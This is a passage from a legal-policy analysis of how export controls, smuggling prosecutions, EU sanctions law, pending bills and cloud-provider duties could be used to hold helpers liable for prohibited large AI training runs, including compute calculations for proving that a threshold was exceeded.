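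An exporter also needs a licence, whatever the destination, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply. At typical efficiency, that many H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the compute threshold for the pause in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### People who deal with the chips afterwards

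Section 764.2 of the regulations, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, prohibits anyone from acting to "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a forbidden act. The words "permit" and "approve", which are not in the general federal statute on accessories, fit a sales director who approves an order without handling the goods.

A breach can lead to an administrative fine as well as a prosecution. The obstacle in *Cisco* does not arise because Congress and the bureau have mentioned helpers in these rules. The bureau does not always have to prove fault. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the bureau could impose civil penalties on an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules.

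General Prohibition Ten is the closest thing in export law to a facilitation offence. Nobody may buy, sell, store, use, transport, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. 50 U.S.C. 4819 contains the same ban, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* states that it applies to non-Americans.

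Knowledge is enough for a breach of General Prohibition Ten, so a shipping firm that carries chips it knows are unlicensed is in breach even if it only wanted its fee. The prohibition also covers help given after the illegal export. Under ordinary accessory law, a technician who repairs smuggled servers a year after they arrive does not aid the smuggling, because it is already complete, but the repair would still breach General Prohibition Ten.

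Suppose the developer in the running example were a Chinese company training on smuggled chips. Those who helped it could be liable even without a law against the training run. The distributor would be liable for the export if it knew where the chips were going. The investor would be liable if he knowingly financed their purchase, though probably not if he had invested in the company long before anyone planned the smuggling. The engineer's liability for using and servicing the chips would depend on whether he knew they had been smuggled.

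In May 2025 the bureau warned that General Prohibition Ten might also apply to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, because Huawei had probably designed or made them in breach of American rules. If it does, a company anywhere that trained a model on Ascend chips could be committing an offence under American law. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped to enforce the guidance. A company operating in both countries could face American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

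A separate rule restricts Americans even when no American product is involved. Under section 744.6, "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, may not support certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work without a licence. Support includes doing a job they know may assist that work. Since October 2022 the section has also restricted them from supplying or servicing equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The bureau later exempted people employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

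Section 744.6 treats the engineer as a principal, which suits a drafter whose main worry is skilled staff moving abroad. But it does not stop an American from training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company, because it applies only if he knows that the work may assist one of the listed uses. A policy statement of May 2025 applied this requirement to AI training for military-intelligence and weapons purposes.

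### What an exporter has to know

The regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. Officials may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning facts.

Knowledge under the export rules is broader than wilful blindness under the *Global-Tech* test, which requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A distributor that ships chips after two evasive answers about their destination has taken no such steps, but it has arguably disregarded what the answers suggested, and that can be enough under the export rules.

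A criminal conviction, unlike a civil penalty, usually requires proof that the exporter acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that acting wilfully normally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. An exporter who misreads a technical table and honestly thinks a chip is below the export-control limit may owe a civil penalty but has not committed a crime.

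The penalty clause punishes anyone who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a breach, "or aids and abets" one, but it does not put "willfully" before "aids and abets". A prosecutor could therefore argue that a helper can be convicted with a less culpable state of mind than the exporter. The argument is weak, because aiding and abetting already requires intent in American criminal law, and it would be strange for Congress to treat the helper more harshly.

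The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The bureau can also bar a person from dealing in American exports, which could put a chip distributor out of business faster than a trial would.

### Warning signs of diversion

Exporters learn what officials expect of them partly from lists of "red flags", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an improper user, use or destination. A company that sees a red flag should ask questions, and it should not tell its staff to withhold awkward information.

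In May 2025 the bureau published guidance listing warning signs specific to AI chips. A buyer might have been founded after the controls began in October 2022, have no visible business online, or give a residential address. A data centre might be unable to show that it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. This last sign is particularly useful because an electricity connection is harder for a paper company to fake than a list of customers.

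The guidance made it harder for a defendant to claim ignorance, because a prosecutor can show the jury a published warning that describes the defendant's customer. It did not create a new offence.

The November 2026 rule turns one warning sign into a presumption. An exporter must get information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the exporter is presumed to know that the sale needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau can use this presumption when it imposes a fine. A criminal court probably could not, because the US Constitution does not allow a judge to tell jurors that they must presume an element of the crime. Jurors could still treat the data centre's failure to provide enough information as evidence that the exporter knew.

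### The smuggling cases

The largest group of cases concerns Nvidia chips bound for China. The Justice Department announced one of them, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025 (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025).

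Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export charge, and that he agreed to cooperate with the authorities. His sentencing date was 18 February 2026.

Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo and lied about where they were going. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reports that he told Lenovo's compliance staff the first batch was for a customer in the United States and a later batch was for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo called the deal an ordinary domestic sale to a buyer who had falsified his paperwork, and court documents do not suggest that it took part in the scheme.

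Two other men in the Gatekeeper case have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong ran a relabelling operation in warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". In May 2025 agents secretly removed a stock of these chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly organised the inspection of the chips before the payment and told the inspectors not to mention China.

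Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break the export statute, although nobody accuses him of buying or selling the chips. Gong faces up to ten years for conspiring to smuggle. A helper's sentence can depend more on which statute prosecutors choose than on how directly he dealt with the goods.

A much bigger case involves people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped fill a warehouse with dummy servers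 to fool an inspector, and that a security camera recorded the men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026. The counts cover export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is still at large, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

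Another prosecution began in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Greg Lui, who owns a computer company, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. He is charged with conspiring to break the export rules, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money.

Two companies further up the supply chain have paid large penalties. Cadence Design Systems, an American firm that makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools to a military university that was under export restrictions because of its work on supercomputers. Some employees had hidden the customer's identity by using another name for it. The criminal and civil penalties came to more than $140 million. In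 February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, in a civil settlement that involved no convictions.

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would end up with servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The minister responsible said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. The charges did not depend on anyone having broken American law.

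### Nobody had to prove what the chips trained

None of these charges required proof that anyone had trained a model. In the Gatekeeper case, the government had to prove what the chips were, where they were going, that there was no licence, and what the accused knew. The Justice Department mentioned generative AI and military uses to explain why the chips matter, but neither was part of the offence. The Cadence case depended on who the customer was, and the Singapore case depended on what the accused had told the sellers.

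This spared the prosecutors a very difficult job. The Gatekeeper ring dealt in about 7,000 chips, which The Wire China calls few compared with the hundreds of thousands that leading developers need. Used together at typical efficiency, 7,000 H100s would still reach 10^25 operations in about six weeks and 10^26 in about 14 months. To charge Hsu with aiding a training run of that size, prosecutors would have had to find the chips in China and show that one developer had used them to train one model.

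Under the November 2026 rule, how the chips are used matters a little more. The rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power only for recommending products or content, so an exporter relying on the exemption has to know what the chips will run. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company. If prosecutors bring a case on either point, they may need evidence about training, which they have not needed so far.

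The smuggling cases are also easier to prosecute than many future cases would be, because many of the accused lied. Someone who relabels a chip or invents a customer in Thailand shows that he knew he was doing wrong. An honest distributor that failed to apply for a licence would leave no such evidence, and the bureau would be more likely to fine it than to recommend a prosecution.

### The European sanctions directive

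In 2024 the European Union required its members to make breaches of EU sanctions a crime. Directive 2024/1226 covers trading in forbidden goods and providing forbidden services, among other acts. Article 4 also requires members to punish incitement and aiding and abetting. For serious trade offences, the maximum prison term must be at least five years. The maximum fine for companies must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

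EU member states usually have to punish only intentional breaches of sanctions, but they must also punish serious negligence in trading military goods or items on the EU's dual-use list. A distributor could therefore be guilty even if it did not realise that a listed chip was going to a sanctioned country, provided any careful trader would have realised. In the United States, it would normally face only a civil penalty, because criminal liability requires wilfulness. The European rule is closer to the German and Swiss weapons offences, which also punish careless suppliers.

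The directive covers a narrower set of rules than American law does. It applies to EU sanctions, such as those against Russia, and the EU has no general sanctions against Chinese AI companies. It does not cover sales that break only the EU's ordinary export-licensing rules, for which each country sets its own penalties. Member states had until May 2025 to change their laws, and that July the European Commission began proceedings against more than a dozen that had not fully done so.

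European courts were already punishing people who passed on chip technology. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for sending technical files to Russia in breach of sanctions. He had supplied no equipment, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had used the files to make a chip.

### Bills that would widen the crime

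Three bills in Congress would extend American export law, and none had passed by December 2026. All will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though members can introduce them again.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, goes furthest. It would ban exports of AI technology to China and imports from it, with violations carrying the existing export penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations, and from financing their AI work. Engineers and investors who broke these rules would be liable as principals rather than accomplices, even if the research was harmless and no chips were exported. Critics pointed out that the import ban might make it a crime to download an open Chinese model such as DeepSeek's.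 Liability would depend on the partner's nationality, which is easy to prove but has little to do with whether the AI system is dangerous.

The bipartisan *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 30 April and went to the banking committee. A House version, which passed the foreign affairs committee in January, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other rival countries, much as it reviews arms sales. This would widen criminal liability only indirectly. If an exporter shipped chips after Congress blocked the licence, existing offences would apply to the exporter and everyone who knowingly helped.

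Of the three export clauses, only the one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March, depends on how the importing country regulates AI. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands, if the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or deploying AI models "at scale". The required laws include government review of AI products before release, measures against job losses, and rules to protect workers and the environment. Probably no country has all of them, so the clause would at first block almost every such export, including those to close allies.

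The clause also lacks much of what makes export offences easy to prove. "Hardware" covers ordinary computers and networking equipment, so the intended use would decide whether a sale was legal. The bill also does not define "at scale". The clause has no penalties of its own. The Secretary could presumably issue the ban under the existing export statute, whose penalties would then apply, but the bill does not say so.

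### Export offences as a model for an AI ban

A licence requirement would make an AI ban easier to enforce because prosecutors would not need to know what happened inside the buyer's data centre. They could check whether a licence existed and trace the chips through invoices and customs records. They could also act before a training run began, as agents did when they stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta. Suppliers would benefit too, because checking whether a sale needs a licence is easier than judging what a customer will do over the next two years.

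Export crimes protect the foreign policy of the state that defines them, and that policy changes. On the day the Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper case, in which many of the smuggled chips were H200s, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics, cites congressional data showing that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies in the following six months. Hsu still committed an offence, because he had no licence and lied to avoid needing one, but it is harder to argue that his 7,000 chips created a danger that the approved shipments did not.

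In another reversal, the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change for a year after a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. Some sellers could therefore have needed a licence to supply a customer in October 2025, not needed one that December, and needed one again a year later.

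Officials also reinterpret old rules. In November 2026 the bureau stated that its 2023 restrictions had always covered some chips sent to third countries for Chinese companies to use remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocked this as a retroactive ban. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The wilfulness requirement should keep an exporter that relied on the earlier advice out of prison, but the exporter might still face a civil penalty.

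A treaty could tie the licence rules to a shared limit on training, so that a state could not relax them whenever it wanted a trade deal. Each member would refuse to export large numbers of chips to any country that had not joined or did not inspect its data centres. The export clause in the data-centre moratorium bill is a crude version of this.

Even then, export law would not restrict training at home. The developer in the running example buys its chips, rents its capacity and trains its model in one country, so nobody needs an export licence. Most of the largest training runs take place in the United States, where anyone may lawfully buy the chips that it was a crime for Hsu to send abroad. A country that wanted the same control over its own developers would have to require a licence to own or sell a large cluster.

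## Cloud and data-centre providers

An export licence controls where a chip goes, but a company can use a chip remotely without receiving it. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the contract at about $100 million and says the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

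Laws written for shipped goods are hard to apply to rented computing, because the chips stay in the data centre. The customer sends in data and code and takes out a trained model, and export law seldom controls any of these. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced private models, but the government never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026.

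The service is also very general. At typical efficiency, the cloud provider in the running example would need about 16,000 H100 chips for three months to supply its 0.5 × 10^26 operations. A company that wanted to run a popular chatbot or train several smaller models could place the same order.

Because a provider's help lasts as long as the run does, it can become an accessory halfway through. If it cuts off a customer for lacking a licence and is right, it has little to fear from a lawsuit, because courts generally won't enforce a contract to help with a crime. If it is wrong, it has ruined a lawful project worth tens of millions of dollars. A statute could help by protecting providers that suspend service in good faith while they check with the regulator.

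### When remote access needs a licence

For nearly twenty years, the American government did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider that also gave the customer controlled software to download could still need a licence for the software.

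In May 2025 the bureau found a way to restrict some cloud services without abandoning that advice. Its rules on weapons and military-intelligence work already covered assistance as well as shipments. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained how those rules might apply to training AI models for companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. An exporter might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider for such training. A provider might also need one to use chips it already had for that purpose, and an American might need one to support the training.

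Crowell & Moring read the statement as requiring, in all three situations, that the person know the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. That would seem to protect most cloud providers, which rarely know what a model is for. But Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* warns that training a model for a Chinese customer is itself a red flag, and that ignoring it could be enough for the bureau to bring a case. The statement is not a regulation, but according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), its practical effect is to give the industry "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement.

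For a foreign provider, action by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a greater risk than criminal prosecution. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that training a model that could support the forbidden uses might put a company on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. BIS can list a cloud provider without a conviction, and a provider that can't buy American chips may not stay in business long. The guidance remains relevant because it interprets restrictions that were still in force in late 2026.

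The November 2026 rule goes further because it doesn't depend on a military purpose. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre that received its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later supplies companies from the embargoed countries with more than the permitted amount of computing power. The bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would exceed the limit about seven times over.

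The rule covers whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Exporters must also warn each buyer that a later change of use will need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A prosecutor could use the warning to show that the operator knew the rule.

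The rule has a large domestic gap. According to the National Law Review, it does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have never been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent chips in a Virginia data centre that it could not rent in Malaysia. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

It is also unclear whether Congress has given the bureau this much power. The export statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) concedes that the statute does not explicitly address remote access. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had lobbied for a change in the law, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bureau now calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. That position is easier to defend for new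 chips, because the bureau can attach conditions to their shipment, than for chips that have been in the same Malaysian building since 2024. An operator charged with a crime could argue that renting out those older chips was never a "transfer".

The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would largely settle whether export controls can apply to remote access. It would let the government extend controls to remote access where using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill grants a power, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would still have to write rules before a provider could break them.

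The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, and like the other export bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Advocates had pressed for a vote since at least February, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) described cloud access as a loophole for "foreign bad actors". *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, which supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

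ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia, without waiting for Congress, won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The bureau uses the same fraction when it decides whether a Chinese company is a data centre's main remote user. A supplier with Nvidia's market position can impose a rule on cloud companies by contract, although breaking a contract is not a crime.

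### The unfinished rule on customer checks

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered data centres inside the United States. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records of their addresses, payments and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A wilful breach could have led to 20 years in prison under the emergency-powers statute that the proposal relied on.

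The reporting duty came from an executive order of October 2023. Until the department chose its own test, the order covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a very large cluster in a single data centre. The developer in the running example split its run between two sites, so its provider might have had nothing to report even if the developer had been foreign.

The proposal appears never to have become binding, because the department had issued no final rule on either part by December 2026. President Trump removed the basis for the reporting duty when he revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order he had signed in January 2021, which remained in force.

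Customer checks have instead entered American law through chip licensing. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter sending certain chips to China must show that the recipient will use "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Neither this condition nor the similar requirement in the November rule creates a general duty for cloud providers to know their customers, and neither applies to the all-domestic run in the example.

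### Legal protections for hosting companies

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its customers is not liable for illegal information or activity that it does not actually know about. If it finds out, it keeps this protection by quickly removing the material or blocking access. For damages claims, it can also lose protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The protection covers both criminal and civil liability, and the AI Act leaves it in place.

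A host can also lose its protection by becoming too involved in its customers' activities. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), which concerned an earlier version of the rule, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not rely on that protection if it had helped sellers to optimise or promote their offers. A cloud provider whose engineers tuned a customer's training run would risk losing protection in a similar way.

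It is doubtful whether Article 6 covers rented training capacity, because it protects providers in respect of "information stored" at a customer's request, and a training run is a computation. However, the Act's preamble lists cloud computing among its examples of hosting, and a developer does store data, code and copies of its model on rented servers. The provider could also argue that storage and computation cannot be separated on a modern cluster. A court would more likely protect the provider against a charge of storing a prohibited model than against a charge of helping to train one.

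The Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. This is only a limited obstacle to AI rules, because a provider can count a customer's chip-hours without reading the customer's files.

The British offence on tools for making AI abuse images has similar exemptions for internet services that carry, temporarily copy or host material for others. The hosting exemption matters because the offence covers possession, and a storage company might otherwise possess its customers' tools without knowing it. The exemption ends if the company has actual knowledge of such a tool and doesn't act promptly. Like Article 6, it protects only storage, so a company that knowingly rented out servers for training such a tool could not rely on it.

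These exemptions add little where the offence already requires knowledge, because the provider loses its protection at about the moment it could first be guilty. They would matter much more if a legislature punished *reckless* help with AI training. A European provider that suspected an unlicensed run but didn't know about it might then be protected by Article 6 even though it met the terms of the offence, at least for whatever counted as storage. An American provider would have no such protection, because section 230, the federal liability shield for internet companies, does not limit federal criminal law.

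### What a provider can see

A provider normally knows who signed the contract and who pays the bills. It knows which chips the customer rented, for how long, and how they are connected. It can also measure network traffic and electricity use, which often lets it distinguish training from other work. In a large training run, thousands of chips start, pause and exchange results together, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day as people use it.

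A cloud provider can't normally see a customer's training data, code or purpose. Customers can rent bare machines and install their own software, and recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. A provider that manages the training software for its customer sees more. No provider can see what the customer is doing at another company's site, where most of the operations in the running example take place.

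Bills are also a crude measure of computation, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. The developer's billed hours yielded 0.5 × 10^26 operations but could in theory have yielded more than twice as many. An investigator can narrow the range with other records, which the next section covers.

A provider's engineers know more about large customers than the billing records show. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta used its own data centres, but a customer renting that many chips would constantly need the provider's help, and engineers who repair a cluster every day tend to learn what it is used for. A prosecutor trying to prove that the provider knew what the customer was doing would therefore find better evidence in the support tickets than in the contract.

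Contracts affect how much a cloud provider may find out about its customers. Providers typically forbid illegal use and reserve the right to suspend a customer, but promise not to look at the customer's data except to run the service or obey the law. AI developers insist on this promise partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to companies whose models compete with their own.

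Providers may not be free to report what they suspect. The Stored Communications Act, an American statute from 1986, generally bars companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public from volunteering customers' records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. A provider that only suspected an unlicensed run might have to wait for a subpoena, so a law that relies on providers to report suspicions should explicitly allow them to.

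The provider could add a contract term requiring every customer above a certain size to state how large its run will be, whether it is using other sites and what licence it holds. Honest answers would give the provider the information it needs, while a false answer would be good evidence against the developer and would normally clear the provider.

### Three ways to make providers liable

A legislature could leave providers under the ordinary rules for accessories, give them a duty to check and report, or require a licence for large clusters. Only the first option would make a case against the provider depend on proving that its customer committed a crime.

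| Design | What the provider must do | When the provider in the example would be guilty | Closest existing or past model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only with actual knowledge | Stop helping once it knows | If it kept the service going after learning that the run was unlicensed and would pass the limit | Article 6 of the Digital Services Act |
| Duty to check and report | Verify large customers, ask about their plans and tell the regulator | If it did not ask or did not report, even if the run turned out to be lawful | The January 2024 proposal |
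| Licensing of large clusters | Obtain a licence and keep to its conditions | If it had no licence or broke a condition, whatever the customer did | The pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres, repealed in November 2026 |

#### Actual knowledge

Cloud providers tend to prefer the first design. They compare themselves to landlords and electricity companies, which sell something everybody needs without questioning their customers. They say that making them investigate would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to providers in countries that require less investigation.

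The comparison with an electricity company is fair when a customer rents eight chips, but much weaker when one rents 16,000, because the provider has negotiated that contract for months and may have built the cluster to the customer's design. The strength of the argument about foreign competition depends on how a government writes the rule. The 2024 proposal applied to American providers, so a customer could have avoided it by choosing a foreign one. The November 2026 rule covers American chips even in foreign data centres, so customers have fewer alternatives, although they could still use a data centre with Chinese chips.

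The main problem with requiring actual knowledge is that a provider can arrange not to have it. Providers have good commercial reasons to use encryption, resellers and strict confidentiality, and each of these helps keep them from knowing what customers are doing. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply to a provider that never had cause for suspicion.

#### A duty to check and report

Researchers who study computing power as a way to govern AI mostly favour going further. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that providers could keep records, check customers' claims about their work and sometimes enforce the rules by withdrawing access. They point out that training a leading model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide from the company that owns the machines.

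Reporting also helps a regulator detect a developer who exceeds the legal limit by using several suppliers, which no provider can detect alone. If the provider and the distributor in the running example both had to report customers who reached a tenth of the limit, a regulator could add up the two reports before the run was finished. A reporting threshold set at the legal limit would have missed this developer, because neither supplier's share exceeded it.

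Privacy advocates object that identity checks make cloud companies act on behalf of the state. A journalist or dissident abroad may rent a small server because nobody at home can connect it with her, and thieves may target stored passport details. This was a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which required identification from foreign customers however little they rented. It is much weaker against a duty that applies only to rentals of thousands of chips or more, because dissidents do not rent clusters of that size.

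Reporting could still harm the companies that do rent them. The reports would give officials a list of serious AI projects, including when each one started and how big it was, and competitors and foreign spies would want to see it. A legislature could limit the reports to identity, quantity and dates, forbid other uses and punish leaks, but the list would still be worth stealing.

Banks have worked under a similar duty for decades, and their experience suggests that it could also produce too many reports. American banks and other financial firms file millions of reports of suspicious activity each year, many of them to protect themselves, and investigators cannot read them all closely. An AI regulator would receive far fewer, since there are few customers of this size. Providers would also file fewer reports to protect themselves if the duty were triggered by a number of chip-hours rather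 than by suspicion.

The penalty for failing to report should be much lower than the penalty for knowingly helping with the run, because the provider has only stayed silent and its customer may have done nothing wrong. A fine for carelessness and a short prison term for deliberately false reports would be easier to justify than the 20 years that the 2024 proposal would have allowed.

#### Licensing large clusters

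The United States briefly ran a scheme for approving whole data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign operators apply for advance approval, which allowed exporters to ship them chips without a separate licence each time. In January 2025 BIS split the scheme in two. Companies with the broader approval could build data centres in most of the world but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule abolished the approvals.

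A domestic law could require similar approval to own a cluster, with conditions on security, records and customer checks. Its main advantage over a reporting duty for cloud companies is that it would also cover developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. It would also be easy to enforce, because inspectors can count chips without understanding what they are computing. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would give inspectors there initial data to check.

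The number of innocent owners this would affect depends on the threshold. At typical efficiency, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a country with that limit could safely exempt clusters of that size. The same cluster would reach 10^25, the limit in the superintelligence bill, in less than ten months. A limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty would also affect owners of far smaller clusters.

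Smaller providers complain that licensing favours Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can afford the lawyers. Civil-liberties groups worry that officials could delay a licence to punish a company they disliked, or use licences to bargain with other governments. The reversals in American chip policy make the civil-liberties groups' worry hard to dismiss. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce it.

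The three designs can also be combined. A country could license the largest clusters, require their operators to report large customers, and reserve prison for people who knowingly help with an illegal training run. The regulator could answer each report by telling the provider whether the customer had a licence, which would make it hard to dispute what the provider knew.

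## Proving that help went to a prohibited training run

To convict someone of aiding an illegal training run, prosecutors must prove that a prohibited run took place, that the accused's help went into it, and that the accused had the required mental state when giving it. They will rarely have a regulator's letter to show that a cloud provider knew its customer had no licence. No court seems to have decided such a case, because the bans it would depend on are still proposals.

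### Whether a prohibited run took place

Investigators would probably start with a bill for computing time. Suppose the law sets the limit at 10^25 operations, as the Sanders bill would, and each of the developer's chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. A run that reaches the limit then needs:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

Dividing by 3,600 gives about 6.9 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips would supply in 29 days.

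An invoice for 10,000 chips over 29 days shows that the customer had enough capacity to break the law. It does not show that the customer broke it, because the invoice counts hours while the offence depends on the operations used to train one model. The same 6.9 million chip-hours fit all of these explanations:

| What the customer did | Operations used to train the largest model | Does it reach 10^25? |
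|---|---|---|
| One run, with each chip sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations a second | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| One run at 4 × 10^14 | 10^25 | Yes, just |
| One run at 3 × 10^14 | 0.75 × 10^25 | No |
| Four equal runs at 4 × 10^14, each training a different model | 0.25 × 10^25 | No |
| Running a finished chatbot for the public | None | No |

Uncertainty about the chips' speed could be enough for an acquittal if the developer went only slightly over the limit. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow a 30 per cent margin of error in the estimates of training computation used to decide who must notify the Commission. The developer in the running example used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than its legal limit. With a 30 per cent margin, an expert could testify only that the true figure lay between 0.84 × 10^26 and 1.56 × 10^26, and the lower end of that range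 is lawful.

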